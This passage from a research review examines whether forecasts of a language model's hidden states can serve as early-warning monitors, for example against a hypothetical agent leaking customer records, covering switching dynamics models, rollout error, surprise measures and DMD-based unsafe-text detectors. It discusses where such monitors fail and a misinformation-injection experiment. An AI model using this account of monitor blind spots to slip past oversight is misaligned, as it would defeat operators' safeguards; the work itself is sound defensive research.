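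Harrasse and colleagues then used the regimes to avoid wrong answers. They gave each regime a value based on whether solutions that passed through it tended to be right or wrong. The language model wrote the first quarter of each of four solutions, and the program continued only the one with the best score, before generating further solutions and choosing a final answer. This beat a majority vote in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 percentage points on average, although each setting had only 18 to 50 hard problems. The score depends partly on the dynamics model, because it includes the probability and value of transitions between regimes. But the information about failure comes from labelled outcomes, and the method applies it to states the run has already reached, which is closer to assessing the current state than to forecasting a later one.

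### Moving to another model

A dynamics model would be more useful if it transferred from one language model to another. Carson and Reisizadeh trained one on Llama-2-70B solving school maths problems (GSM-8K) and applied it elsewhere.

| Language model tested | Questions | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | GSM-8K (maths) | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-70B | StrategyQA (multi-step general knowledge) | 0.65 |
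| Llama-2-70B | CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM-8K | 0.48 |
| Gemma-7B | GSM-8K | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 0.37 |

The score falls by about 0.1 when the questions change and by 0.25 or more when the model family changes. The 0.73 in the top row overstates performance, because the dynamics model was trained and tested on the same data, all the available trajectories for that model and task. The drop between families is expected, because nothing in training makes a given direction in Llama's hidden states mean the same thing in Mistral's.

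Dynamics models also become less accurate after much smaller changes to the network. When Harrasse and colleagues swapped dynamics models between a base model and its reasoning version, R-squared fell by between 14% and 29% of its value. A company that fine-tunes its agent every few weeks would probably have to refit the dynamics model each time.

### Forecasting a change of belief

In one experiment, Carson and Reisizadeh tried to forecast a failure as well as the hidden states. They had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B reason about twelve misinformation themes, such as vaccine myths and conspiracy theories. Some runs were clean. In others, the researchers inserted misleading prompts at steps they had fixed in advance. This gave about 3,000 trajectories of roughly 50 sentences each. At every step they also put a true-or-false question about the false claim to the model and computed a belief score,

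belief = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)),

which is 0 if the model rejects the claim and 1 if it accepts it. Most runs either stayed near 0 or jumped to near 1, so they used three regimes: factual, in between and misinformed. A small network converted hidden states into belief scores.

The switching model predicted the next state with an R-squared of 0.72 on Llama and 0.69 on Gemma. It also predicted whether the belief score would end above 0.5, with an accuracy of 0.88 on Llama and 0.85 on Gemma. This is one of the few cases where a model of hidden-state dynamics has been used to predict a failure.

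These accuracies are hard to judge because the study doesn't say, in the main text or the appendix, at which step it forecasts the final belief. An accuracy of 0.88 would be a remarkable early warning at step 5 of 50 but poor at step 49, since beliefs rarely change once they have jumped. The study also doesn't report a "no change" baseline, which would predict that the final belief is the same as the current one.

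Knowing which runs were poisoned with misleading prompts might be enough to predict most outcomes without any hidden states. Clean and poisoned runs came in pairs, so if every clean run ended in rejection and 76% of the poisoned ones ended in belief, predicting rejection for clean runs and belief for poisoned ones would be right 88% of the time. I don't think we can rule this out from the published numbers.

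The comparison with simpler methods is also uncertain, because Carson and Reisizadeh report different numbers in their text and their table. For predicting the next state, a single linear model has an R-squared of about 0.45 in the text, but 0.35 and 0.33 in the table. A GRU, a standard recurrent network, has 0.57 to 0.58 in the text, but 0.48 and 0.46 in the table. For predicting the final belief, the baselines' accuracy ranges from 0.62 to 0.78 in the text and from 0.52 to 0.68 in the table. The switching model outperforms the baselines in both sets of numbers, but its lead over the best baseline is either 10 points or about 20.

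Carson and Reisizadeh also simulated runs with their model, and the final belief scores had much the same distribution as those from real runs. This is a weaker result than predicting individual runs, because a model can match the distribution and still be wrong about a given run. The misleading prompts came from outside the language model, so no dynamics model could have predicted them from the hidden states. At best, it could predict how the language model would respond to them.

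### Twenty tokens ahead in Mistral 7B

A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to safety research, had much less success with a similar idea. They gave Mistral 7B 100-token passages from a large collection of web pages, books and code, and had it write 20 more tokens. They tried to use the hidden states of the first 100 tokens to predict either the hidden state at token 120 or a summary of the states from token 100 to 120. They tried small neural networks, transformers and fine-tuned language models as predictors, and several ways of compressing the input, including averages, PCA and a learned projection.

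None of the predictors worked well. The team compared every prediction with every actual outcome on a grid, which would have shown a diagonal line if each prediction had been closest to its own outcome. The grid showed horizontal stripes instead, because the predictors gave nearly the same output for every input.

They repeated the experiment with sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model produces to summarise a text's meaning. A single-layer network now produced a faint diagonal. Adding layers lowered the error and removed the diagonal. The team found this strange and wondered whether the grids were a reliable test, but a forecast can become less informative even as its error falls.

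### Why squared error leads to averages

Suppose the next hidden state has a 60% chance of being at +10 on some coordinate and a 40% chance of being at −10. Training a predictor on squared error pushes it towards forecasting the average, +2, even though that state never occurs. This forecast has an average squared error of 0.6 × 8² + 0.4 × 12² = 96, the lowest of any forecast. A forecast of +10 would be exactly right 60% of the time, but its average squared error is 0.4 × 20² = 160.

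Wang and colleagues write the average squared error of any predictor as the sum of two parts. The first is the spread in outcomes that can't be predicted from the input, and the second is the squared distance between the predictor and the conditional mean, which is the average outcome given the input. Training can only reduce the second part. The less information the input contains about the outcome, the closer the conditional mean is to the overall average. If the first 100 tokens contain little usable information, the best predictor gives almost the same answer for every passage, which is what the AI Safety Camp team saw. A poor choice of input or too little training data could also have produced this result, so it doesn't prove that the information was missing.

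This is a serious problem for an alarm because failures are rare. Suppose a coordinate ends up at 0 in healthy runs and at 100 when the agent leaks customer data. If 2% of the possible continuations lead to a leak, the best forecast under squared error is 2. An alarm set at 50 would not go off, even though the risk may be large enough to act on. A probe trained directly on which runs leaked would instead give a score of about 0.02, which the operator could compare with the usual risk.

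One remedy is to forecast a distribution instead of a point. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) does this for a Qwen model, before the model writes the first token of its answer. It forecasts the layer-18 hidden state averaged over the whole answer. The researchers sample several answers to each prompt so the forecaster can learn how much they vary. They compare point forecasts with a Gaussian distribution and with a flow, a more flexible model that can represent several separate clusters of outcomes. A switching model also contains a distribution of this kind, since each regime has its own drift and noise. But the usual scoring method discards this distribution by averaging the regimes into one vector, as in the forecast of 8.5 above.

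### Sentences and paragraphs

Twenty tokens is roughly one sentence, so the AI Safety Camp forecasts reached about as far ahead as those of Carson and Reisizadeh. Several differences may explain why only one group's forecasts were useful. The hidden state at the end of a sentence always comes from the same kind of position, whereas token 120, for example, may be a comma, a name or half a word, and much of its hidden state reflects which of these it is. Small choices of wording also tend to cancel out over a sentence, because the next step of a calculation has a similar hidden state whether it follows "the total is 12" or "that makes 12".

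The texts also differed, since answers to benchmark questions follow a fairly regular course and web passages are much less predictable. Part of the R-squared may even come from identifying the kind of question. If maths answers occupy one region of the hidden-state space and general-knowledge answers another, a forecaster that uses only the region will beat one that predicts the overall average. A baseline that predicts the average state of the run so far would show how much of the score comes from this. Carson and Reisizadeh compared the size of the jumps at the two time scales but not the accuracy of forecasts, so the advantage of sentences is plausible but not measured.

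*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) used an even coarser step, a whole paragraph. A linear map predicted an embedding of the next paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states at a paragraph break, and a decoder turned that embedding into text. The embedding is a summary of the text rather than a hidden state, but predicting it also tests how far ahead the information reaches. The decoded text scored 0.55 for similarity to the real paragraph, on a scale where identical meaning scores 1. Text written with no context scored 0.20, text written from the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, and text that Llama wrote again with the full context scored 0.82.

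The forecasts captured the subject much better than the details. The decoded paragraph was at least in a related field in 76% of cases, but it shared details with some supporting facts in only 3%. That would be enough to anticipate that an agent is about to write an email about customers, but probably not whether the email will contain their addresses. In a related test on Gemma-2-9B, text generated from hidden states just before the paragraph break had a similarity of only 0.12 to the next paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break itself. A long forecasting step therefore doesn't guarantee an early warning, because the information about the next paragraph mostly appeared when that paragraph was about to begin.

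### When the next token is known

The most accurate forecasts of hidden states come from methods that wait until the next token has been chosen. Developers first used these methods to speed up text generation through speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass instead of generating them one by one. *EAGLE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a draft model that predicts the large model's next hidden state and reads the next token from it. The next hidden state depends on which token is sampled, and giving the draft model that token as well as the hidden states increased the speedup from 1.9 times to 2.8 times.

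Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, use a dynamics model to shape the language model itself. They call the method NextLat. During training, a small network receives the current hidden state and the token that actually came next, and predicts the next hidden state:

ĥ_(t+1) = p(h_t, x_(t+1))

Here x_(t+1) is the next token and p is the small network. Training reduces the gap between ĥ_(t+1) and the true h_(t+1) by adjusting both the small network and the language model. The language model therefore learns hidden states that are easy to update from one token to the next. Training treats the true state as fixed in each comparison, which prevents it from closing the gap by making all hidden states alike.

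The aim is to make each hidden state a belief state, which contains everything in the earlier text that helps predict the rest. An ordinary transformer doesn't need one, because attention can look up earlier tokens again. Teoh and colleagues prove that perfect training would produce belief states. The hidden state h_t gives the probabilities for the next token. Together with that token, it gives the next hidden state, which gives the probabilities for the token after that, and so on to the end. If this chain works from h_t alone, then h_t must already hold all the information from the earlier text that helps predict the rest. This would remove one of the two obstacles to forecasting described at the start, that some of the information needed is in earlier tokens and not in the latest hidden state.

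The benefit depends on the task. On a number puzzle that requires planning, accuracy rose from 33% with ordinary training to between 55% and 59%. In models trained on short stories, linear probes predicted tokens up to 20 positions ahead better than in models with ordinary training. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters gained little. Its average score on standard tests was 59.2%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training, and it was slightly worse at predicting the next token.

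NextLat does not remove the other obstacle, which is sampling. The text and the next token together determine the next hidden state, so a predictor given both has only one outcome to fit. Before the software draws the token, many next hidden states are possible, and a predictor trained with squared error would average them. In the customer-records case, NextLat's small network could predict the hidden state that follows the first token of a call to the email tool. A monitor would ideally predict whether the agent will make that call before the token is drawn.

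The small network can also draft text by itself, repeatedly drawing a token from the predicted probabilities and updating the hidden state. Teoh and colleagues use such drafts to make generation up to 3.3 times as fast, and on text from books the full model accepted nearly five drafted tokens in a row on average. Each draft is one possible future, so a monitor could in principle produce many of them and count how often they end in failure. That would avoid the averaging problem, but errors build up as a draft gets longer, and five tokens are far too few to get from a database search to an email. The method also requires training the language model this way from the beginning, and Teoh and colleagues leave its use on already trained models to future work. After training, the language model runs without the small network.

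## How forecast error grows with the horizon

NextLat's drafts stay reliable for about five tokens, and a useful alarm would have to forecast much further ahead. A dynamics model's one-step accuracy is a poor guide to how far ahead it can forecast, because after the first step of a rollout its inputs are its own predictions instead of real hidden states.

### One-step and rollout error

Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, defines two errors for the same dynamics model f. The one-step error gives f the true hidden state every time:

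R_1 = average of ‖f(h_t) − h_(t+1)‖²

The rollout error gives f the true state only at the start. From then on f receives its own output, and after H steps the forecast is compared with the state the network really reached:

R_H = average of ‖ĥ_(t+H) − h_(t+H)‖²

where ĥ_t = h_t and each later ĥ is f applied to the one before. The R-squared values of 0.51 and 0.68 from Carson and Reisizadeh are one-step scores. They don't measure how good the same models would be ten sentences out. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of dynamics models for quadrotor drones, reports the ratio of rollout error to one-step error, and a ratio above 1 means that feeding predictions back has made the forecast worse.

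At each step of a rollout, the forecasting model makes a fresh error and enlarges or shrinks the error it already had. For example, suppose the forecast is off by 2. If the model turns a gap of 2 between two inputs into a gap of 3 between its outputs, and the fresh error is 1, the next forecast may be off by as much as 4.

The stretching factor L is the largest factor by which f can enlarge the distance between two states. If e is the typical one-step error, measured as a distance rather than a squared distance, Hong's bound is

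error after H steps ≤ e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

With e = 1, it gives these values:

| L | 1 step | 8 steps | 16 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 5.7 | 8.1 | Never above 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 16 | Grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 1 | 11.4 | 35.9 | Grows exponentially |

All three models have the same one-step error. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) derives the same inequality for the dynamics models robots use for planning, and concludes that one-step training controls plan quality only indirectly.

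The bound is a worst case, and actual errors can be much smaller. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) points out that errors are vectors, so successive ones may cancel as well as reinforce one another. Hong's example for L = 1 is a random walk, where each step adds an independent random move. Its squared error after 16 steps is 16 times the one-step value, while the bound allows 256 times. The walk doesn't reach the bound, although Hong cites it to show that the bound is sharp. A constant bias does reach it, because a model that misses by 1 in the same direction at every step is off by 16 after 16 steps, which is a squared error of 256. A small systematic error therefore does far more harm over a long rollout than random errors of the same size, even though their one-step scores are the same.

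A single L also leaves out a lot of variation. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) measured the stretching in a visual planning model and found that it changes substantially with the current state. A forecast may therefore stay accurate for many steps in one part of a run and for very few in another.

### A perfect model still loses sight of the future

Hong's scalar example shows how a forecast decays when the dynamics model has no flaw at all. The state is a single number that follows

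z_(t+1) = 0.9 z_t + noise

with a noise variance of 1. The best forecast multiplies the current value by 0.9 at each step. One step ahead, its squared error is 1, which is just the new noise. Two steps ahead, the noise from the first step has shrunk to 0.9 of its size and contributes 0.81, and the second step adds another 1, for a total of 1.81. In general,

R_H = (1 − 0.9^(2H)) / (1 − 0.9²)

which gives about 4.29 at eight steps and 5.08 at sixteen, and levels off at 5.26.

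The error levels off at 5.26, which is the variance of the state itself and therefore the error from always guessing the average. The forecast's R-squared is 0.81 at one step, 0.19 at eight and 0.03 at sixteen. By sixteen steps, the error has grown only fivefold, but the forecast has lost nearly all its information about the state.

In this example, the R-squared at H steps is the one-step R-squared raised to the power H. If hidden states behaved the same way, an R-squared of 0.68 for the next sentence would fall to 0.31 at three sentences, 0.15 at five and 0.02 at ten. But real hidden states have thousands of directions, and some of them change slowly. A run about customer emails will probably still be about customer emails ten sentences later, while the wording of the current sentence will have stopped mattering. A forecast could therefore give more warning of a failure that shows up in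 the slow directions than of one that shows up in the fast ones.

### When a small error is worthless and a large one harmless

If a network's hidden state is always the same vector, a dynamics model that outputs this vector has a one-step error of 0 and a rollout error of 0 at every horizon. But the vector contains no information about the text, so it can't support better predictions than each token's overall frequency. Hong calls this collapse. Any method that trains a network to be predictable, including NextLat, has to prevent it.

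In Hong's other, opposite obstruction, a network can predict the next token as well as possible while its rollout error keeps growing. This happens when the hidden state has one part that fixes the probabilities for the next token and another that the output matrix ignores, and the ignored part does a random walk. Good token prediction is therefore not evidence that the states are easy to roll out.

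*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports a similar case in an artificial set-up. A small Qwen model receives a blend of the likely tokens at each step instead of one sampled token, while the researchers steer its hidden states. In one run, the most probable tokens repeated in a seven-token cycle, but the hidden states never settled into a cycle. Small differences between hidden states grew by about 9.5% per step, doubling roughly every eight steps.

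A monitor's forecast therefore has to be scored on what the operator cares about, such as the risk of a leak, and not on the distance between the predicted and actual hidden states.

### Model error

Better training can reduce the part of the forecast error that comes from the dynamics model itself. The best measurements come from speculative decoding, where draft models work from their own predicted states. With EAGLE on Vicuna 7B, Zhang and colleagues found that the large model accepted 79% of drafted tokens when the draft model worked only from true states, and 67% when four of the states were its own predictions. Each rate counts only drafts whose earlier tokens had all been accepted. Multiplying the five rates, for zero to four predicted states, gives a probability of about 21% that the large model accepts five drafted tokens in a row.

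Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, measured how the accuracy of forecasts falls with distance in models with one billion parameters. When a NextLat model drafted code, its top choice matched the full model's for 92% of first tokens, 42% of third tokens and 23% of eighth tokens. They then added a second dynamics model that predicts further ahead by forecasting a summary of several tokens at once. This raised the match at the eighth token from 23% to 34% on code, but only from 25% to 29% on a web-text dataset.

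Another remedy is to feed the draft model its own output during training. *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) stopped requiring the drafts to match the large model's hidden states and trained the draft model to predict the right tokens directly. By itself, this change improved the first drafted token but made the second much worse, because the draft model's output no longer resembled the states it had been trained to take as input. Feeding its output back during training fixed that. The new version, which also draws on several layers and more training data, made generation about 1.4 times as fast as its predecessor. However, *Improving Tail-Augmented Speculative Drafting with Hidden State Mixing and Gradient Detach* (2026) reports that draft models for Llama-3.1-8B trained on four such steps lose accuracy after the fourth token.

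EAGLE-3 gives some reason to doubt that a monitor should forecast hidden states. Its designers began by forecasting hidden states and got better results once they forecast tokens directly. A monitor could also forecast its target directly, using a separate predictor for each horizon. According to *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026), this partly avoids the build-up of errors.

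There is a theoretical reason to expect direct questions about the future to work better than step-by-step rollouts. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (2026) studies hidden Markov models, simple random processes whose visible output depends on an unseen state. For a broad class of them, a fixed amount of memory is enough to answer any question about future events to a given accuracy, however far ahead those events are. The same memory can be too small to generate that future one symbol at a time. "Will this run end in a leak?" is a direct question that needs no rollout. A poor rollout therefore need not mean the information is missing, although the theorem doesn't show that a language model's hidden state contains the answer.

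### Random token choice

A dynamics model cannot predict which token the software will draw, however much it is trained. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) show in *Chaos in reason* how much one token can change a run. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs of prompts whose input vectors differed by a tiny amount, and removed chance by having the software always pick the most likely token. In about 90% of pairs, both runs wrote the same tokens for a while, and their hidden states sometimes moved closer together, until one token differed and the runs abruptly diverged.

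The error stays small and then becomes large within a few tokens, rather than growing smoothly as in Hong's bound. For this reason, Jaca and colleagues couldn't estimate a reliable overall growth rate, and Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, lists the rate during text generation as unmeasured. In weather forecasting, such a rate implies a limit on how far ahead any forecast can reach, however good the instruments. Language models presumably have a limit too, but there is no figure for it.

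Ordinary sampling can cause forks of this kind even without a disturbance at the start. Suppose each sentence has a 10% chance of containing a token choice that changes the course of the run. After ten sentences, a forecast of the most likely course would still apply to only 35% of runs.

### Input from users and tools

The remaining error comes from outside the network. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a standard identity to split the uncertainty about an agent's run:

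total uncertainty = sum over turns of (uncertainty about the action, given the history so far + uncertainty about the response, given the history and the action)

In the customer-records run, the action term covers how the agent will phrase its database query, and the response term covers what the database returns.

*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) found that the model's uncertainty about its next token rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool response, and that search results raised it more than Python output did. Forecasts that cross a tool call are therefore likely to be weakest just after it, when the agent is deciding what to do with the new information. Making a new forecast once the response arrives can address this. However, if a failure depends on the response, the alarm can't come any earlier than that, which leaves only the rest of that turn, or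 the turns before the harmful action, to intervene.

Uncertainty about a run also differs from risk. An agent can word a harmless email in a hundred ways, and it can be completely certain to attach the raw records even when sharing them would cause harm.

### Training a network to be predictable

A developer could train the network to make its hidden states easier to forecast, instead of building a better forecaster. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) hypothesises that hidden states follow nearly straight paths over short stretches, and penalises bends between randomly chosen tokens. *Semantic Step Prediction* (Yuan, 2026) moves the penalty to the boundaries between reasoning steps.

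Yuan placed a special marker after every step in 6,132 worked solutions to competition problems and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on them. Alongside the usual next-token training, the model paid a penalty whenever the move from one marker's hidden state to the next pointed in a different direction from the previous move. The test used 3,400 other solutions, which the model read rather than wrote. The forecast simply continues the last move:

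ĥ_(k+m) = h_k + m · (h_k − h_(k−1))

where h_k is the hidden state at marker k and m is the number of steps ahead. Yuan divides the squared error by the squared length of the true state, so a forecast of all zeros would score exactly 1.

| Training | Error 1 step ahead | Error 3 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | 0.955 | 5.688 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.600 | 2.797 |
| Penalty at random tokens | 0.226 | 0.836 |
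| Penalty at random step boundaries | 0.010 | 0.155 |
| Penalty at consecutive step boundaries | 0.006 | 0.093 |

The choice of position accounted for most of the difference. The model in the last row solved 73.0% of school maths problems, the same share as the model with ordinary fine-tuning, so the penalty didn't reduce accuracy there.

Yuan also converted the forecast and true states into token probabilities and compared the top tokens. With the trained model, they matched 93.4% of the time at one step, 71.1% at two and 34.1% at three, compared with 19.1%, 10.1% and 8.3% with the frozen model. At three steps, the trained model's forecasts are still close to the true states by distance, with an error of only 0.093, but about two in three give the wrong top token.

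### Testing the 168-fold improvement

Yuan's main result is that training made forecasts 168 times more accurate, measured as the frozen model's one-step error divided by the trained model's. The comparison is weak because the frozen model's forecast continues the last move, which is a bad way to predict that model's path. Yuan scores the bend between two consecutive moves as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, and the frozen model's average is 1.269. The average cosine is therefore about −0.27, so each move tends to point partly back the way the last one came.

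If every move has the same length d, continuing the last move gives a squared error of 2d² × 1.269, or about 2.5d², while predicting no change gives d². Predicting no change would therefore reduce the frozen model's error from 0.955 to roughly 0.38. A small network that Yuan trained to correct the straight-line forecast has almost the same error, 0.385.

The improvement is large by every measure, but the 168-fold figure depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline. The improvement is about 66-fold against a baseline error of 0.38, and about 105-fold against the model with ordinary fine-tuning, which had at least seen the step markers before. With the learned correction on both sides of the comparison, the error falls from 0.385 to 0.0016, a factor of about 240. The straight-line comparison also gave 39-fold and 335-fold improvements on two other small models.

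Yuan's conclusion that the frozen model's trajectory has no coherent structure is less secure. At three steps, the learned correction has an error of 2.0 on the frozen model, twice that of predicting all zeros. This shows that the predictor failed, perhaps for lack of data, but not that the trajectory has no structure to predict. Carson and Reisizadeh's single linear map found structure in models without such training.

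When Yuan searched for the stored state closest to each one-step forecast, leaving out the two states used to make it, the closest state was from the correct step 92.2% of the time. That couldn't happen if all the states had become alike, so outright collapse doesn't explain the gain.

### What predictability would buy for safety

In Yuan's test, which used solutions with human-labeled errors, a smooth path did not indicate correct reasoning. Smoothness separated correct solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.509 on the frozen model and 0.564 on the trained one. It identified the wrong step less than 7% of the time on either model, compared with 15 to 20% for guessing. A wrong derivation can evidently follow as straight a path as a right one, though a probe trained on the states might still find errors that smoothness misses.

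The penalty may have made the marker states predictable without making the network's behaviour any more predictable. The forecast for the next marker uses only states from before the next step, while the true state at that marker comes after the network has processed the step. If the forecast nearly matches the true state, the true state can contain little that depends on the step's content. Yet the network solves as many problems as before, so it must store that content elsewhere, presumably in the hidden states of other tokens, where attention can still reach it.

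Such training, applied to the customer-records agent with a marker after each turn, might produce a smooth path from searching to writing to sending. The path could look the same whether or not the email contains the raw records, because that detail would be in the tokens of the working file.

If the training reached the states that drive behaviour, developers could learn the normal course of a run from unlabelled data, forecast several turns ahead with a rule that takes very little compute, and measure before release how far ahead those forecasts stay accurate. They would need access to training, and the model might lose some ability. The version with penalties at random tokens solved 66.9% of the school maths problems, compared with 68.8% for the frozen model. Tool responses would remain as unpredictable as before.

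Yuan's experiments cover maths solutions and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and don't test whether the training helps a monitor. To find out, researchers could fine-tune the same agent with and without the penalty, then train identical failure probes on both versions. If the probes on the straightened version warned later or missed more leaks, the training would have stripped the monitored states of information that a monitor needs.

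## Prediction error and unusual trajectories as warning signs

Once the network computes its next hidden state, the distance between that state and the forecast can serve as an alarm, even if the forecast reached only one step ahead and the dynamics model was trained without examples of failure. This works only if failures produce larger prediction errors than most healthy runs do.

### Scaling the error

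A raw distance is a poor score because some directions of the hidden state are always harder to predict than others. The usual remedy is to scale the gap by the normal error:

score = √(eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e)

Here e is the actual state minus the predicted one, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors on healthy runs, which describes how large the errors usually are and which of them tend to occur together. This is the Mahalanobis distance. If the errors in different coordinates are uncorrelated, it is the ordinary distance computed after dividing each error by its usual size.

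Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, with usual errors of 4 and 0.5, and the forecast is (10, 3). If the actual state is (14, 3), the score is 4/4 = 1. If it is (10, 5), the score is 2/0.5 = 4. The second state is much more unusual, even though it is only half as far from the forecast. If the errors follow a bell curve, 61% of ordinary steps score above 1 and only about one in 3,000 scores above 4. But an alarm set at 4 would still go off in more than a quarter of failure-free replies of 1,000 tokens, assuming the errors are independent.

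### Unusual states, unusual moves and unusual forecasts

Suppose that in healthy runs the customer-records agent's hidden state is near (0, 0) while it searches the database, near (10, 0) while it drafts the summary and near (20, 0) while it sends the email. A state at (10, 30) is unusual regardless of the states before it. A jump from (0, 0) straight to (20, 0) is an unusual move between two ordinary states, because the agent has started to send something without drafting a summary. A detector that only checks whether each state is near healthy ones would miss this jump, but the forecast error would reveal it. The detector would catch a slow drift to a state no healthy run has reached, but each forecast error may be small if the forecaster receives the true state at every step.

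Both signals measure something that has already happened to the trajectory. They give an early warning only if the unusual behaviour comes before the harm, for instance if the jump appears while the agent is still filling in the recipient's address. Strictly, anticipating the failure would mean forecasting, during the database search, that the state several turns later will be unusual. This is harder, because a forecaster trained on squared error tends to predict the average, and one trained on healthy runs has no examples of the states that failures lead to. None of the detectors described below makes such a forecast.

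### Surprise and correct answers

Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, studied what a language model is doing when its hidden states are hard to predict. They insert an extra layer, called PHi for "prediction of hidden states", into the middle of the model. It has three parts:

1. An encoder turns the hidden state h_t into a bell-curve distribution over a code z_t.
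2. A decoder rebuilds the hidden state from a random draw of that code. The layers above receive only the rebuilt version.
3. A prior, which is a small transformer, predicts the distribution of z_t from the earlier codes alone.

The PHi loss is the gap between what the encoder found and what the prior expected:

PHi loss at token t = KL( q(z_t | h_t) ‖ p(z_t | z_1, …, z_(t−1)) )

where q is the encoder's distribution, p is the prior's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the two bell curves have the same spread, it equals half the squared distance between their centres, measured in units of that spread. It is then the anomaly score above in another form.

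Training minimises the PHi loss plus the usual next-token loss. Unpredictable information in the code raises the PHi loss, so the layer learns to keep it only if it helps to predict later tokens. The code has as many numbers as the hidden state, so the bottleneck comes from this penalty and the random draw, not from a shorter vector. The bottleneck also makes PHi different from a plain forecast error. Shuffled words would give most forecasters a high error, but they contain little worth storing, so their PHi loss is low.

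Herrmann and colleagues added the layer to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and left the model's own weights unchanged. The PHi loss was higher on novels and code that the model had presumably never seen than on shuffled words, multiplication tables or software licences it had memorised. They then had the model write several solutions to each of a set of school maths problems and paired a right solution with a wrong one. The solution with the higher PHi loss was right significantly more often than chance. On competition problems, they looked separately at pairs in which the wrong solution was the more probable text. In these pairs, a high loss was strongly associated with the right answer on hard problems but not on easy ones. Their tentative explanation is that wrong solutions to hard problems tend to be too simple.

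So an alarm that stopped the more surprising solution would have stopped the correct one more often than the wrong one. This is evidence against treating surprise as a sign of failure, at least for mathematics in this model.

It doesn't establish the opposite rule either. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, used a related measure that compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of a small prediction head that lacks the model's latest full computation. On MiMo-7B, the correct solution had the lower divergence in 67% of pairs from the competition problems, and Mistral 7B behaved similarly. They suggest that some models oversimplify their reasoning and others overcomplicate it. The two studies used different models and different measures, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. Either way, an operator would have to find out for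 each model whether high or low surprise is the warning sign. The smoothness of Yuan's trajectories, a simpler measure of predictability, barely separated right solutions from wrong ones.

Both measures correlate weakly with the difficulty of the problem, at about 0.08 for PHi and 0.18 for the later measure. An alarm based on surprise would therefore go off more often on hard tasks, whether or not the run was failing, which is the confusion described in the second premise. PHi loss also rises when the model has to copy random text, because the layer must store the text for later. An agent that copies order numbers into a report it is allowed to write could therefore look much like one that copies them into a leak.

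### Two linear models in competition

Labelled examples of successes and failures can show which kind of surprise is bad. Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, fit one linear model to correct responses and another to hallucinated ones, meaning fluent but false text. They then check which model better predicts a new response.

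A separate embedding model reads the finished text and produces a vector for each token, so the method doesn't use the hidden states of the model that wrote the response. It therefore works on commercial models whose hidden states are inaccessible, but the results aren't direct evidence about forecasting a network's own states.

The fitting technique is dynamic mode decomposition, which engineers also use on fluid flows. Wilson and Akrout reduce each token's vector to 500 numbers, y_k, and append products of the most important ones, so that a linear rule can capture some curved motion. The extended vector is z_k. Least squares then gives a matrix A that best predicts z_(k+1) as A z_k. They do this twice, and the score for a new response is

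ΔE = √(sum of squared errors of the hallucination model) − √(sum of squared errors of the correct model)

counting only the errors in y. Suppose a response has three transitions. The hallucination model's errors are 2, 3 and 6, which combine to 7, and the correct model's errors are 1, 4 and 8, which combine to 9. The score is −2, which points to a hallucination even though the correct model did better on the first step.

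On 8,000 pairs of true and false summaries, balanced accuracy ranged from 80.1% with a tiny embedding model to 99.3% with one based on Llama-3. Balanced accuracy averages the share of false responses caught and the share of correct ones passed, so guessing gives 50%. Two details make the top figure less impressive. Wilson and Akrout changed the Llama-3 model so that each token's vector also draws on the tokens after it, which makes the next vector much easier to predict because the current one already contains information about the next token. They also report accuracy at the threshold that gave the best result.

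The score dropped sharply on other data. On FELM, a set of answers on subjects such as maths and science, labelled sentence by sentence, the best embedding model reached 68.4%, against 67.1% for GPT-4 acting as a judge. On biographies, scores ranged from about 65% to 69%. The drop suggests that the summaries contain some easier clue, perhaps a difference in style between the true and false versions. Accuracy also fell, to between 49% and 63%, when Wilson and Akrout fitted the matrices with one embedding model and tested them with another.

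Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026), in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, applied the same idea to unsafe text. They fitted one model each to safe prompts, unsafe prompts, safe responses and unsafe responses, then added up the prediction errors. On one safety dataset, Aegis, the best F1 score was 77.0, for responses of at least 150 tokens. In the study's comparison, a guard model fine-tuned for the task scored 86.8.

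Their results on a second dataset, BeaverTails, include a rare test of whether the prompt's trajectory alone can predict an unsafe response. The best F1 was 73.1 on all texts and 83.4 on those of at least 150 tokens. A monitor that labeled every response unsafe would have scored about 72 and 80. These baselines are high because about 56% of all the responses, and about 67% of the long ones, were unsafe, as implied by the reported recall and accuracy. With the response included, F1 was 80.0 and 86.7, so most of the useful information came from the response itself, too late for the monitor to prevent unsafe text.

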